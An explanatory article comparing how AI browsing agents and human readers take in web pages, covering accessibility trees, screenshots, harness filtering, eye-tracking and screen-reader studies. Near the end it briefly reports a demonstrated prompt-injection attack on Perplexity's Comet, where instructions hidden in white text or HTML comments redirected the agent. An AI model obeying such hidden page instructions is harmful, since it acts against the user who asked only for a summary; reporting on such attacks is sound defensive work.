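# How AI browser agents read web pages, compared with people

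## How a web page becomes input for a person and for a model

A browsing agent is a language model that operates a web browser to carry out a user's task, such as finding a train, comparing kettles or filling in a form. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) gives Perplexity's Comet, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome as examples. The model reads and acts on the page only through a harness, the code that prepares its input and carries out the actions it chooses. The observation is what the harness passes to the model about the page at one step, and it can be text, a screenshot or both.

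A person who opens a web page sees a picture of it, one screenful at a time. Some agents get the whole page and others get only part of it, depending on what the browser builds from the page and how much of that the harness passes to the model.

### From code to picture and to tree

A page arrives as HTML, text in which tags mark each piece as a heading, paragraph, link and so on. As *Accessibility tree* on the web developer reference site MDN explains, the browser converts this markup into the Document Object Model (DOM), an internal tree with an object for every element, attribute and run of text. Scripts that come with the page can then add, delete or rewrite parts of the tree, so a minute after loading, the DOM may look quite different from the HTML the server sent.

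The browser makes two more things from the DOM, one of which is the picture of the page. It uses the site's styling rules (CSS) to work out the size, position and colour of every element, then paints the result. This process is called rendering. The painted page is usually taller than the window. The part currently inside the window is called the viewport, and anything a person has to scroll down to see is below the fold.

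The other is the accessibility tree, a reduced tree for screen readers (programs that read a page aloud to blind users) and other assistive software. Each object in it has a name, a role (such as "button" or "list"), a state (such as "checked") and sometimes a longer description. A site's developer cannot edit this tree directly. According to the New Zealand Government's *Browsers, code and assistive technologies*, the developer has to change the DOM or add ARIA attributes to it. These attributes tell assistive software what an element is and what to call it.

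So the picture and the tree both come from the DOM, and neither comes from the other. Nothing forces them to agree.

A button can have one name on the screen and another in the accessibility tree. The browser computes the name in the tree, called the accessible name, using an algorithm set out in *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2024) by the W3C, which publishes web standards. The University of Illinois' *Accessible Name Calculation* (2020) summarizes the algorithm as an order of priority. Two ARIA attributes come first: aria-labelledby, which points to another element's text, and then aria-label, which holds the name itself. HTML's label and legend elements come next, followed by the text inside the element. If a button displays "Buy now" but has an aria-label of "Add to basket", its name in the tree is "Add to basket". Automatic translation can also cause a mismatch, because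 the browser leaves aria-label text in the original language when it translates a page, according to Fronteers' *What determines the accessible name of an element?* (2024).

### One small page in three forms

Here is part of an invented shop page.

```html
<main>
  <h1>Camp kettle</h1>
  <img src="kettle.jpg" alt="Steel kettle on a stove">
  <p><s>$49</s> <strong>$39</strong></p>
  <button aria-label="Add to basket">
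    <img src="basket.svg" alt="">
  </button>
  <p class="sr-only">Delivery costs $6 extra.</p>

  <!-- a long block of reviews, left out here -->

  <h2>Refurbished</h2>
  <p>The same kettle, checked and cleaned: $29</p>
  <a href="/kettle-refurbished">See this offer</a>
</main>
```

The fragment doesn't show that the photograph kettle.jpg has the words "Lid sold separately" printed across one corner. It also doesn't include the site's stylesheet, a separate file with a rule that moves any element of the class "sr-only" ten thousand pixels off the left edge of the screen. Developers use this trick to give screen-reader users text that other users don't need.

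The accessibility tree below uses a simplified version of the notation from *Snapshot testing* by Playwright, a tool that programs use to control a browser. Each line gives a role, followed by a name or text. The codes e7 and e12 are the kind of identifiers that a harness attaches to elements so that a model can refer to them.

```
- main:
  - heading "Camp kettle" [level=1]
  - img "Steel kettle on a stove"
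  - paragraph:
    - deletion: $49
    - strong: $39
  - button "Add to basket" [ref=e7]
  - paragraph: Delivery costs $6 extra.
  - heading "Refurbished" [level=2]
  - paragraph: The same kettle, checked and cleaned: $29
  - link "See this offer" [ref=e12]
```

The first screenful shows "Camp kettle" in large type over a photograph of a kettle on a stove. The words "Lid sold separately" run across the corner of the photograph. A small grey "$49" with a line through it appears under the photograph, followed by a large bold "$39" and then, at the bottom of the window, a round orange button with a drawing of a basket and no words.

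| On the page | In the DOM | In the accessibility tree | In the first screenful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current price | "$39" | "$39", without size or colour | Large and bold |
| Old price | "$49" inside an s tag | "$49" with the role "deletion" | "$49" with a line through it |
| Basket button | Its aria-label and an image file | Button "Add to basket" | A drawing of a basket |
| Delivery charge | The sentence and a class name | The sentence | Nothing |
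| Words in the photograph | Nothing | Nothing | "Lid sold separately" |
| Refurbished offer | Present | Present | Nothing until the reader scrolls |

None of the three is complete. A person on the first screenful can learn that the lid costs extra but not that there is a delivery charge, while the tree includes the delivery charge but not the extra cost of the lid. Scrolling would bring up the refurbished kettle but never the delivery line. W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* likewise counts content as visible if it changes the pixels of any part of the page that is in the viewport or can be scrolled into it. Being "below the fold" is therefore different from being "hidden", though the two are easy to confuse when discussing what agents read and people don't.

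Small choices by the developer would change the table.

The old price has the role "deletion" only because the fragment uses the s tag, HTML's element for text that no longer holds. MDN's *&lt;s&gt; HTML strikethrough element* shows that tag next to a plain span with a line drawn through it by CSS, and the two look alike on screen. With the span, the tree would contain "$49" and "$39" with nothing to mark which is out of date. Even the s tag got this role fairly late. Firefox adopted it in version 116, after the working group responsible for ARIA decided on the change, according to Mozilla's *Request to revise mapping for &lt;s&gt; element*. The role also helps only if the software that reads the tree passes it on. Most screen readers do not announce a struck-out price, according to the accessibility blog Web Axe, and a harness that prints names without roles would omit that information too.

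University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques* compares several ways of hiding text. The CSS settings "display: none" and "visibility: hidden" remove it from both the picture and the tree. Moving text off the screen, as the kettle fragment does with its hidden line, removes it from the picture only. The attribute aria-hidden removes text from the tree but leaves it visible to people. All of these leave the text in the DOM, so an agent whose harness sends raw HTML may receive sentences that are in neither the picture nor the tree. The HTML alone may not show that they are hidden. In the kettle fragment, the only clue is the class name "sr-only", because the rule that hides the line is in another file.

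An element can be missing from the accessibility tree and still have an effect. In one of the W3C's examples, a heading hidden with "display: none" supplies the accessible name of another heading through aria-labelledby. Iqbal points to hidden form fields, which the browser submits with the rest of the form.

The basket button gets its name only from its aria-label. Its picture has an empty alt text (the description that a developer writes for an image), so without the label the button's name would be an empty string. Real pages do contain elements with no name. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) shows part of the tree of a shop's administration page, where link number 10 has no name, though other links have names like "SALES" and "REPORTS".

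### What the harness passes on

*Region4Web* (2026) describes how the browser's tree is usually prepared for a model, using a method it takes from BrowserGym, a widely used research framework for web agents. The harness fetches the tree, drops nodes with no accessible content and prints each remaining node as a line with an identifier, a role, a name and a value. BrowserGym also drops wrapper elements that have no properties of their own. According to *Region4Web*, this flattens groups. On a page listing twelve kettles, the wrapper may be the only thing that ties a price to its button. *Region4Web* therefore keeps wrappers that hold two or more branches with visible content. If an image or link has no name, it prints the image's file address or the link's target instead.

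Filtering can remove a good deal even from a tiny page's accessibility tree. Cloudflare's */accessibilityTree*, which documents a service that captures these trees for agents and other uses, shows that the tree of a bare example page has four nodes with the default filter and seven without it.

The harness also sets how far down the page the text goes. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the standard test environments for browsing agents, with working copies of shops, forums and other sites. The environment can deliver a page as HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot, and can limit any of these to the viewport so that the observation fits into a model with limited room for input. With that limit on, an agent that reads the page structure as text does not receive the refurbished kettle's text, just as a person who has not scrolled does not see it. The command-line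 tool in Playwright's *Snapshots* captures the full page by default, but the caller can limit the depth of the tree or search for a phrase. An agent that searches for "Camp kettle" may get back only a few lines around the match.

For a screenshot-based agent, the observation is an image of the viewport. In *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide for site owners on a Google website, Kulikowski and More write that a model can judge what matters from the colour, size and closeness of elements in the image. The image doesn't show where a link leads or what a button will do when pressed. Text can also be incomplete. If a developer styles a plain box to look like a button and attaches a script to it, the DOM still lists it as a plain box. Kulikowski and More conclude that modern agents combine images and text. Products differ on this, and each one's documentation is a better guide than a general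 statement.

A hybrid agent receives both text and a screenshot, and its harness needs a way to match the two. *VisualWebArena* (2024) draws a numbered box on the screenshot around every element that a user could click or type into. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes the data that BrowserGym provides for the same overlay, including a unique identifier for each element, the coordinates of its box and a number from 0 to 1 for how much of it is visible. The text and the screenshot can still cover different parts of the page. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) gives its agent the tree and a numbered screenshot, and its prompt has to include a warning that an element in the tree may be missing from the image.

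### The agent's loop

An agent works in steps. At each step, the harness produces an observation, the model chooses an action, and the harness carries it out in the browser. In the formal version by Zhou and colleagues, the choice at step *t* depends on the user's task, the current observation and all earlier observations and actions.

Many agents keep less than that. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, note that a long series of pages can overflow the model's input or confuse it, so agents commonly keep only the latest observation together with the model's own earlier responses. A price from two pages back then survives only if the model wrote it down at the time. (People forget prices too, of course, but they can usually recall having seen one.)

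Suppose the user asks for the cheapest way to buy the camp kettle. A text-based agent with the full tree has both the $39 and $29 prices in its first observation and can open the refurbished offer at once, with an action like "click e12". A screenshot-based agent's first image doesn't show the cheaper offer, so the agent has to scroll before it can compare prices, and nothing in the image gives it a particular reason to scroll. The inputs only determine what each agent can do at first, and either could still choose badly.

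An agent can specify what to click in two ways. One is to give an element's ID. In Zhou and colleagues' environment, an agent can write "click [1582]" when the observation contains the line "[1582] Add to Cart", so it chooses an element by picking an entry from a list. The other is to give a position on the screen in pixels, which the model has to estimate from the image. Some harnesses accept both. The web agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) can use an element's reference or a point measured from the top left corner of the viewport, and the report cautions that such points differ from positions on the full page or on a resized image. If the harness shrinks a screenshot before the model gets it, the model's coordinates have to be converted back to the original scale.

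The mistakes a model makes depend on the kind of input it gets. A model that works from a list of elements can pick one with a misleading or empty name because it can't see what the element looks like. If it works from an image instead, it can recognise the right button but miss it by twenty pixels. Element identifiers can also become outdated. Playwright's references are valid for only one snapshot, so when the page changes, the agent needs a new snapshot before it acts again.

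### Content that has not loaded, and moments that no observation covers

"The whole page" can only mean what the DOM currently contains. On an endless feed, scripts fetch the next entries when the reader nears the bottom, and until then those entries are not in the DOM, the tree or any picture. If the kettle shop loaded its refurbished offers this way, the text-based agent would lose its advantage and have to scroll as a person does. Content can also be missing at the start of a visit. Cloudflare warns that on pages built mainly by scripts, its tree may be empty or incomplete because the browser counts the page as loaded before the scripts have finished drawing it. Cloudflare suggests waiting until network traffic stops.

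Timing is the other limit. A person watches a screen as it changes, with lapses that eye-tracking studies measure, while an agent sees it only at separate moments. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) puts the usual interval for screenshot-based agents at three to five seconds. The agent misses any message that appears and vanishes between screenshots, and it sees a video as a few stills. One of the paper's test tasks asks how many of five customer reviews contain the word "excellent", but the page shows the reviews in rotation, so each screenshot captures at most one.

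Li and Shi built a layer that captures extra frames between steps and has the model write a line about each new thing in them. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the review question correctly in three steps. On their 100 tasks with moving or spoken content, the layer raised success by up to 48 percentage points for some models, without retraining. They wrote those tasks to be unsolvable from still screenshots, so the figure is good evidence that agents lose such content and that a harness can recover much of it. We can infer little from it about how often this loss matters on an ordinary shop page.

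Text-based agents also take snapshots, so the same objection applies to them, though the details depend on the markup. *Hiding and updating content*, by Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, gives the example of a slide deck in which every slide but the current one has the aria-hidden attribute. If the rotating reviews worked that way, the tree would contain one review at a time, while the raw HTML would contain all five from the start. Boxhall and colleagues also describe aria-live, an attribute that makes a screen reader announce a change as it happens. A blind user would hear "Your message has been sent", but an agent that fetches the tree a few seconds later gets the sentence only if it is still there.

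The page can also change while the model is choosing an action. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They call an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent observed but is no longer valid when the agent carries it out. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives an example from a hotel booking site, where a promotional pop-up drifts across the page and blocks the search results. The agent takes a screenshot, works out where the Close button is and clicks, but the button has moved by then, so the agent misses repeatedly. *OSWorld 2.0* says that no amount of further reasoning helps, which seems right for an agent that clicks at coordinates. An agent that selects the button by an identifier should at least avoid this particular miss, because the identifier refers to the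 button wherever it is.

Waiting longer after each action doesn't always help. If the pause is too short, the model gets a partly loaded page, but if it is too long, a brief message can disappear before the model sees it. Su and colleagues found that the official agent scripts for OSWorld pause for between 0 and 10 seconds. They instead added a small second model that monitors the screen continuously and interrupts the agent when something relevant changes. On 49 web tasks with moving content, this raised a large model's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%, a difference of roughly two tasks. The time savings were clearer. On 100 OSWorld tasks, the time spent on anything other than the model's reasoning fell by a third, while the success rate stayed about the same.

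## Eye-tracking and screen-reader studies of human reading

An agent can miss a message because no screenshot captured it. People also miss things that stay on the screen, because they look elsewhere or skim, and they miss everything below the point where they stop scrolling. Much of what researchers know about this comes from eye tracking, which records where on the screen a person looks.

### What an eye tracker records

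When people read, their eyes make quick jumps (saccades) along the text and pause between them (fixations). According to Marino (2017), research suggests that little thinking happens during the jumps. Studies therefore count the pauses. A common method is to draw a box around each item on the page and check whether a fixation lands inside it. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, count a film or a heading as examined if it got at least one fixation of 60 milliseconds or more.

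A fixation is a low bar for deciding that someone has read something, and it can overstate or understate what they took in. *Banner Blindness* (Nielsen, 2007) describes a woman whose gaze landed on an advertisement while an open menu covered it, so the tracker recorded a fixation on something she couldn't see. Readers can also take in a word without looking straight at it, as the mailing-list post *F-Shaped Pattern For Reading Web Content* (Dean, 2006) pointed out about the last words of lines. The equipment also makes errors, such as assigning a fixation to a word on the wrong line.

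A run of fixations is better evidence of reading than a single fixation. *On the Influence of Reading Sequences on Knowledge Gain during Web Search* (2024) counts a fixation as part of a reading sequence if it lands at most four words past the previous one, or back among words the sequence already covers. But a reading sequence doesn't show that the person understood the text. *Designing for Understanding* (2026), a study of privacy notices, adds a questionnaire to the eye tracking to find out how people interpreted what they read.

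### How far down the page people look

The best-known figures come from the Nielsen Norman Group, a usability consultancy that Jakob Nielsen co-founded. In 2010 Nielsen reported that people spent 80.3% of their time above the fold, according to *"Users will scroll" says Nielsen* (Charman-Anderson, 2010). *Scrolling and the illusion of completeness* (Oldfield, 2020) reports that the group's 2018 study put that share at 57%, and the share for the first two screenfuls at 74%.

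The 2018 study had 120 participants. According to UXmatters' *Debunking the Myth of the Fold* (2020), they spent more than 42% of their viewing time on the top fifth of a page and more than 65% on the top two fifths, whatever the page's length.

The drop from 80% to 57% may partly reflect people learning to scroll, but the share above the fold also depends on the height of the window, the length of the page and what is on it. Charman-Anderson objected in 2010 that Nielsen's pages suited people who wanted a quick answer, and that absorbing articles would have spread attention more evenly. The fold itself does seem to matter. McGill University's *Content positioning* cites a 2015 finding by the group that people viewed the 100 pixels just above the fold 102% more than the 100 pixels just below it.

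Chartbeat, which sells audience measurement to publishers, appears to have found the opposite. Its chief executive, Tony Haile, wrote that 66% of attention on a normal media page is below the fold. Neuroscience Marketing's *It's Time to Forget the Fold* quotes this figure alongside Nielsen's 80%. Chartbeat's *Scroll behavior across the web* explains such results using a sample of 25 million visits, with the fold at about 700 pixels. Just over 80% of visitors saw the area around 550 pixels, and on article pages about half reached 1,500 pixels. The top of the page was in view for about four seconds. Among people who scrolled to around 1,200 pixels, that area was in view for nearly three times as long.

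Chartbeat records which part of the page is in the window while the visitor is active, whereas the Nielsen Norman Group records where the eyes point. A banner beside an article gets as much time in view as the article does, even if nobody looks at it. Viget's *Should You Use a Custom Scroll Indicator* reports that, in an eye-tracking test, 24 readers of a long article rarely noticed anything outside the top centre of the screen.

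The averaging method can also reverse the result. Suppose one visitor spends 10 seconds on the first screenful and leaves, while another reads five screenfuls for 15 seconds each. Together they spend 85 seconds, 60 of them (71%) below the fold. Averaging each visitor's share instead puts 60% of the time above the fold, because the first visitor spent 100% of the visit there and the second spent 20%. Chartbeat writes about readers' collective time, to which people who read to the end contribute the most.

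Chartbeat's data also come only from customers who allow it to pool them. The company had a commercial reason to publicise the result. MarTech's *Chartbeat Demonstrates Below-the-Fold Ad Placement Is More Valuable Than Originally Assumed* describes its effort to persuade publishers that advertising space lower on the page was worth more. As the figure spread, it changed from a share of time to a share of visitors, with Poynter (2014) reporting that nearly two-thirds of people who open a home page go below the fold.

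I would not treat either set of numbers as a refutation of the other.

Chartbeat's *Scrolling in the Deep* reports that 35% of desktop users leave a page without scrolling. On the camp-kettle page, the $29 offer would never appear on those visitors' screens.

Time in view is the closer counterpart to an agent's observation, because both record what was available to the reader rather than what the reader used. The fold limits an agent as it limits people only if the agent's observation stops at the viewport.

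### The F-shaped pattern

People also skip much of what is in the window. Nielsen (1997), in *How Users Read on the Web*, found that 79% of test users always scanned a new page, while 16% read word by word. Nielsen later used timing instead of observation in *How Little Do Users Read?* to estimate that people stay only 4.4 seconds longer for every 100 words added to a page. At 250 words a minute, that is enough time to read 18 of them.

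In 2006 Nielsen reported that this scanning often roughly follows the shape of an F. Memex's *F's the letter when it comes to reading web pages* quotes his account of a study that recorded 232 people on thousands of pages. They first read across the top of the content, then moved down and read across again, usually over a shorter distance, and finally scanned down the left side. The F shows up on a heat map, which colours each part of a page by how much people looked at it.

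Some of that shape may come from the text itself. In a mailing-list reply, *F-Shaped Pattern For Reading Web Content*, Kathuria (2006) argued that finding the start of a line takes longer than reading its last word, and that gaps between paragraphs break up the map vertically. Together, these effects would produce something like an F on almost any page of paragraphs. This is a fair objection to treating the F as a strategy, but either way, people look less at words on the right and lower down.

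The Nielsen Norman Group narrowed its claim in a later review. According to the group, people scan in an F pattern when the text has little formatting, they want to be quick, and they aren't interested enough to read every word. If the subheadings are good, they may look at those and skip the text between them. Someone who wants a price or a date may jump around looking for digits, and a highly motivated reader may look at nearly everything. The group also found the F pattern on phones and a mirrored version in Arabic.

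Recent studies further limit where the F pattern applies. Kang and colleagues analysed eye-tracking data from 87 people choosing films on screens like those of a streaming service. Each screen had ten rows of fifteen films, with five films per row visible at a time. Across 2,375 screens, attention fell from top to bottom as the F predicts, but the pattern did not hold when people swiped sideways through a row. People also mostly ignored the row headings and went straight to the films. *RecGaze* (2025), which introduced the data, cites earlier work that found an F in some grids but not in image search. For dashboards (screens of charts and figures), *Not Always Top-Left* (2026) cites a bias towards the upper left but concludes that layout, meaning and the user also shape attention.

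The F-pattern is therefore a reasonable first guess for how people scan a plain page of text, but a poor one for an online shop. Some agent builders have still applied it beyond text. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (Mostafa and Saha, 2026), which presents a hybrid agent modelled on human browsing, uses the F-pattern to argue that an agent should prefer a small arrow to the large label beside it. That may be good advice about menus, but the F-pattern describes how people scan text, and the Nielsen Norman Group's review explicitly excludes how they inspect navigation bars.

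### Banner blindness

People also skip things that look like advertisements, a habit called banner blindness. Nielsen reported in 2007 that across hundreds of pages, people almost never fixated on banners, whether they were scanning quickly or reading closely. They also skipped parts of the site that only looked like ads. If the kettle shop put its refurbished offer in a bright box at the side of the page, some shoppers might miss it because it looked like an ad, but its text in the accessibility tree would stay the same.

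Nielsen noted exceptions even then. People did look at text ads on search results pages, and the more an ad resembled the content around it, the more they looked.

Newer evidence suggests that the habit of ignoring ads is less uniform. Schmidt (2022) estimated that people were likely avoiding 43% to 46% of banner ads embedded in mobile pages. *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements on Search Engine Results* (2025) covers 2,776 search pages and reports that display ads drew much more attention than earlier work had suggested, while ads styled like ordinary results drew less. People ended about 12% of trials by choosing a display ad and about 5% by choosing an ad styled like a result.

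The task probably matters here. *AdSight* (2025), which compares the same two ad formats, gave 47 participants a product name and a search query, then asked them to click whatever they would normally choose. An ad can be what a shopper is looking for, but it usually isn't what someone reading the news wants. News readers still give ads some attention. In the *Attention Spillovers* experiment, articles that held readers longer also raised their recall of the brands advertised beside them.

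### Reading a page by ear

None of this applies to a blind person using a screen reader, who hears the page as speech. Screen readers work from the accessibility tree, as many text-based agents do, so it's natural to think of such an agent as a kind of screen-reader user.

Screen-reader users rarely listen to a long page from top to bottom. In July and August 2026, the accessibility organisation WebAIM asked 1,780 people what they would do first to find information on a long page (*Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, 2026).

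| First step on a long page | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Go through the headings | 67.8% |
| Use the Find feature | 12.5% |
| Read through the page | 9.7% |
| Go through the links | 6.7% |
| Go through landmarks (labelled regions such as "main") | 3.4% |

Advanced users are more likely than beginners to go to the headings first (72.1% against 41.4%). These figures are self-reported and come from an uncontrolled sample. WebAIM's first survey, in January 2009, used a different question and didn't offer headings as an answer. In that survey, 46% said they would read through an unfamiliar home page and 35% said they would go by its links.

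Screen-reader users can jump between parts of a page by pressing single keys. In JAWS, for example, H moves to the next heading, according to UsableNet's *Screen reader accessibility webinar QA 2025* (2025). One respondent in HeydonWorks' *Responses To The Screen Reader Strategy Survey* first searches a new page for headings and landmarks to get a general idea of the layout.

On the kettle page, a user who starts at "Camp kettle" and presses H lands on "Refurbished", and the next line gives the $29 price. The jump skips the long block of reviews if it has no headings of its own. But it also skips the $39 price and the line about the delivery charge, both of which a text-based agent with the full tree would receive. The developer put the delivery line there for screen-reader users, but this user would hear it only by going back.

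Screen-reader users most resemble agents where the accessibility tree has gaps. Neither gets the words "Lid sold separately" from the photograph, and a button with no name is a problem for both. Such gaps are common. Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026) states that more than one in four images on home pages has missing, repetitive or questionable alternative text, and that nearly half of the images with no alternative text are links. Some screen-reader users now fill these gaps with AI. Of WebAIM's 2026 respondents, 60.1% use it to describe images and 40.6% for guidance with online tasks.

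Screen-reader users and agents are less alike in how they get through a page. A screen reader speaks one word after another, so listening to everything takes time, and the user decides what to hear next. An agent's harness can give the model the whole accessibility tree at once, and the model then has to pick out what matters. A person who shops at the same site every month can also remember where it puts the delivery charge, whereas many agents retain little even from one page to the next.

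The comparison with screen-reader users is weaker for agents that work from raw HTML or screenshots, because they don't receive the accessibility tree that screen readers use. Agents that do receive it may still behave differently from people, so recordings of blind and low-vision people working on the same tasks as agents are a better test of the comparison than the shared input.

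## Product documentation and source code: what agents are given to read

Playwright MCP and Browser Use, two open tools, document in detail what they pass to the model, down to individual settings. The companies behind the best-known consumer browsing agents publish much less detail.

### What each product sends to its model

Microsoft's Playwright MCP is a harness that comes without a model. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model call outside tools, so developers can attach whichever model they like. According to Playwright's *Getting started MCP*, the harness works from the accessibility tree, not from pixels, and most actions automatically return a fresh tree. Playwright gives a reference to every node in the tree, including headings and lists that nobody would click. A developer can also add the position and size of each element's box, which gives a text-based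 agent a rough idea of the layout. Screenshots are optional. Playwright suggests them for charts, image-heavy pages and canvas apps, where a script paints an area of the page directly and leaves no separate elements for the tree to list. Microsoft also offers a command-line version, which it suggests for coding agents.

Browser Use is an open-source agent that runs with many models and comes as a Python library, a command-line tool and a hosted service. A published copy of its code fetches the DOM, layout data and the full accessibility tree from the browser. According to Browser Use's *Agent Settings*, the Python library also sends a screenshot at every step by default. As recently as July 2026, the default was to take a screenshot only when the model requested one.

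The same agent could therefore work from text alone on many steps in July and from text plus a picture on every step in October. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) classifies Browser Use as a DOM-based agent because it sorts hybrid agents by their main input. That is reasonable, but if a study reports only that it tested "Browser Use", readers can't tell whether the model had a picture of the page.

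Some of Browser Use's defaults change the page. Its *Browser Settings* lists several extensions that load automatically, including the ad blocker uBlock Origin and tools for handling cookies. A banner that people see and ignore may therefore never reach the agent. Anyone testing how the agent responds to advertising has to turn the extensions off first. The defaults also leave out cross-origin iframes (embedded pages from another site), which shops often use for payment forms.

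Anthropic's Claude can reach web pages in several ways. The company still offers the Claude in Chrome extension, and says in general terms that Claude sees what is on the page and can read, click, type and fill in forms. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses the extension, it can also read the state of the DOM. In August 2026 the company added a separate browser inside its desktop app, which it announced in *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*.

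Developers can also give the model either of two sets of tools. With the set described in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model requests screenshots and clicks on pixel coordinates, such as 512 across and 742 down. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes a newer set made for browsers, which has 31 actions according to Browser Use. A result for "Claude" means little unless the reader knows which set of tools the tester used.

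OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent (CUA), the model behind its Operator product, is the clearest example of a screenshot-based agent. Search Engine Journal (2026) reports that it works primarily from screenshots. Kang, Jeong and colleagues classify it as vision-based, along with the computer-use agents from Anthropic and Google. They also tested a computer-use agent from ChatGPT in 2026.

Accounts differ on how ChatGPT Atlas, the browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025, reads pages. In a FAQ quoted by Search Engine Journal, OpenAI states that Atlas uses ARIA tags to interpret a page's structure and interactive elements. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) reports that, in tests in the month of the launch, Atlas often failed to select the right day in a date picker, sometimes after several minutes. Vardanyan, whose company makes its own browsing agent, considered this typical of an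 agent that works from screenshots, because each day is a cell only 24 pixels across in a tight grid.

The test is inconclusive. Vardanyan reports that even well-known form builders leave the buttons that control date pickers unlabelled, which would also cause trouble for an agent that relies on ARIA tags. Atlas may well use both kinds of input.

There is even less evidence about what Gemini in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet read. Iqbal lists both as browsing agents in 2026. Kulikowski and More's guide for site owners describes inputs that agents in general use, but doesn't connect any of them to Gemini in Chrome. For Comet, the main evidence is an attack that the browser maker Brave demonstrated. Vardanyan reports that instructions hidden from the user made Comet misbehave when the user asked for a summary of the page. His examples of hiding places are white text on a white background and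 HTML comments, which are notes in the code that browsers don't display. Comments don't appear in screenshots or accessibility trees, so if hiding instructions in them worked, Comet's harness was sending the model something close to raw HTML. But this was in 2025, and Comet may use a different input when it clicks and types.

| System | Input type | Off-screen elements | What the harness filters or cuts | How the agent asks for more |
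|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playwright MCP | Accessibility tree; optional screenshots | Included by default | Content missing from the tree; anything below an optional depth limit | New snapshot, one branch of the tree, text search or screenshot |
| Browser Use (Python library) | Text from the DOM and accessibility tree, plus a screenshot | Text can include them; exact limit unknown | Covered elements, most attributes, cross-origin iframes; ads through an extension | Scrolling, finding text or running an extraction tool |
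| Claude in Chrome | Page content, including DOM state with Claude Code; exact format unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's CUA | Screenshots | Not included | Everything outside the image | Scrolling, then another screenshot |
| ChatGPT Atlas | ARIA tags, according to OpenAI; screenshots unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini in Chrome | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
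| Perplexity Comet | Unknown; the 2025 attack suggests page text | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### How a harness shortens a page

A typical harness that starts with the full DOM removes the elements a person couldn't see, keeps the ones an agent can act on, numbers them, and cuts the result if it is still too long. Each step can lose something the task needs.

The harness must first determine when to capture the page. Browser Use waits at least a quarter of a second by default and allows half a second for network traffic to stop. If the kettle shop takes three seconds to fetch its prices, the first observation may not include them.

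The next decision is what counts as invisible. By default, Browser Use removes elements that are hidden behind others, a feature its documentation calls "slightly experimental". This is useful because, as Vardanyan notes, an agent may click a button in the background while a dialog is open in front of it if the text doesn't show what covers what. But the filter can also remove too much. Kulikowski and More warn that an agent's visual analysis may discard an element that has another on top of it, even a transparent one. They advise making essential buttons larger than 8 square pixels so that the analysis doesn't filter them out. If the kettle shop had a transparent layer over its basket button, a person would still see the button, but the agent might not know it was there.

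A filter that checks only the display and visibility settings keeps the off-screen delivery charge on the kettle page, while a filter that checks position removes it. Removing the charge brings the agent's input closer to what a sighted person sees, but the agent then misses a $6 cost.

A useful harness has to keep plain text as well as interactive elements, because otherwise the kettle page would be reduced to a button and a link, with no price for either kettle. It also has to choose which attributes to pass on. The default list in one copy of Browser Use's code includes an element's role, value, placeholder text, alt text and accessible name. It doesn't include link addresses, so the model would receive the link text "See this offer" but not where the link leads. The code also has "invalid" commented out, or disabled. If a form marks a mistake with a red border and that attribute, a screenshot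 might show the mistake, but text prepared from this list would not.

A later copy of Browser Use's code also limits embedded pages (iframes) to 100, nested no more than five deep. Few pages would reach either limit, and the default exclusion of iframes from other sites probably removes far more.

If the harness reuses element numbers, an agent with an outdated number can act on the wrong element. In Vardanyan's example, a "Delete" button replaces a "Cancel" button and takes its number, 10, so an agent using the old list deletes something instead of cancelling. His system adds a snapshot version to each number, so 1:10 works only with the first snapshot and fails safely after that. Playwright's harness likewise returns an error when it can't find a reference in the current snapshot.

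Numbered labels drawn on a screenshot can cover the elements they identify. Vardanyan found that on a date picker, the labels overlapped so much that the model couldn't read the screenshot. He also tried laying a chess-style grid over the page so that the model could specify a square, such as 4x7. But a grid fine enough to target a 24-pixel button hid the page behind its lines and labels, so he gave up on the idea.

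The last step is to shorten snapshots that are too long. Vardanyan's system, for example, allows 50,000 characters per snapshot. If a page goes over the limit, a small model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) reads the full tree and selects the parts the main model needs. Its instructions are to keep forms, buttons and navigation but trim repetitive lists to their first five items.

This works well for filling in a checkout form but could go badly wrong for shopping. If a page lists 50 kettles and the cheapest is number 37, the main model receives no information about it, even though the harness had the complete page. The shop's sorting order then determines what the agent can compare. A person can also stop after the first five kettles, but can see that the list goes on.

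The main model gets a note listing the missing references and sometimes asks for them. In a comparison with GPT-5.1 as the main model, Vardanyan's trimmed version made 34% more tool calls, which he attributes to occasional requests for missing content. The increase doesn't show how often the model should have asked for missing content but didn't.

According to Browser Use's *Available Tools*, the agent can handle a long page by scrolling, jumping to a piece of text or extracting content. Extraction can run on a separate model, and the documentation suggests a small, fast one. In that case, the main model works from the other model's account of the page. If that account leaves out the word "refurbished", nothing in it will indicate the omission to the main model.

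### What one page costs in tokens

Harnesses shorten pages mainly because of cost. Models process text in short chunks called tokens, each about four characters long in English, and companies charge by the token. Playwright's documentation rates the token cost as low for its snapshots and high for screenshots. Kulikowski and More also call screenshots expensive to analyse. But pdufour compared sample pages in *Writing a browser-use agent from scratch* and found screenshots far more practical than HTML.

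The kettle fragment's HTML is too clean for its simplified tree to be much shorter. Without the comment about reviews, the HTML has about 390 characters and the tree about 335. With a reference on every line, the tree grows to about 415 characters, longer than the HTML. Both come to roughly 100 tokens. According to an older version of Browser Use's documentation, a screenshot takes 800 to 1,000 tokens with GPT-4o, which is eight to ten times as many as the text here.

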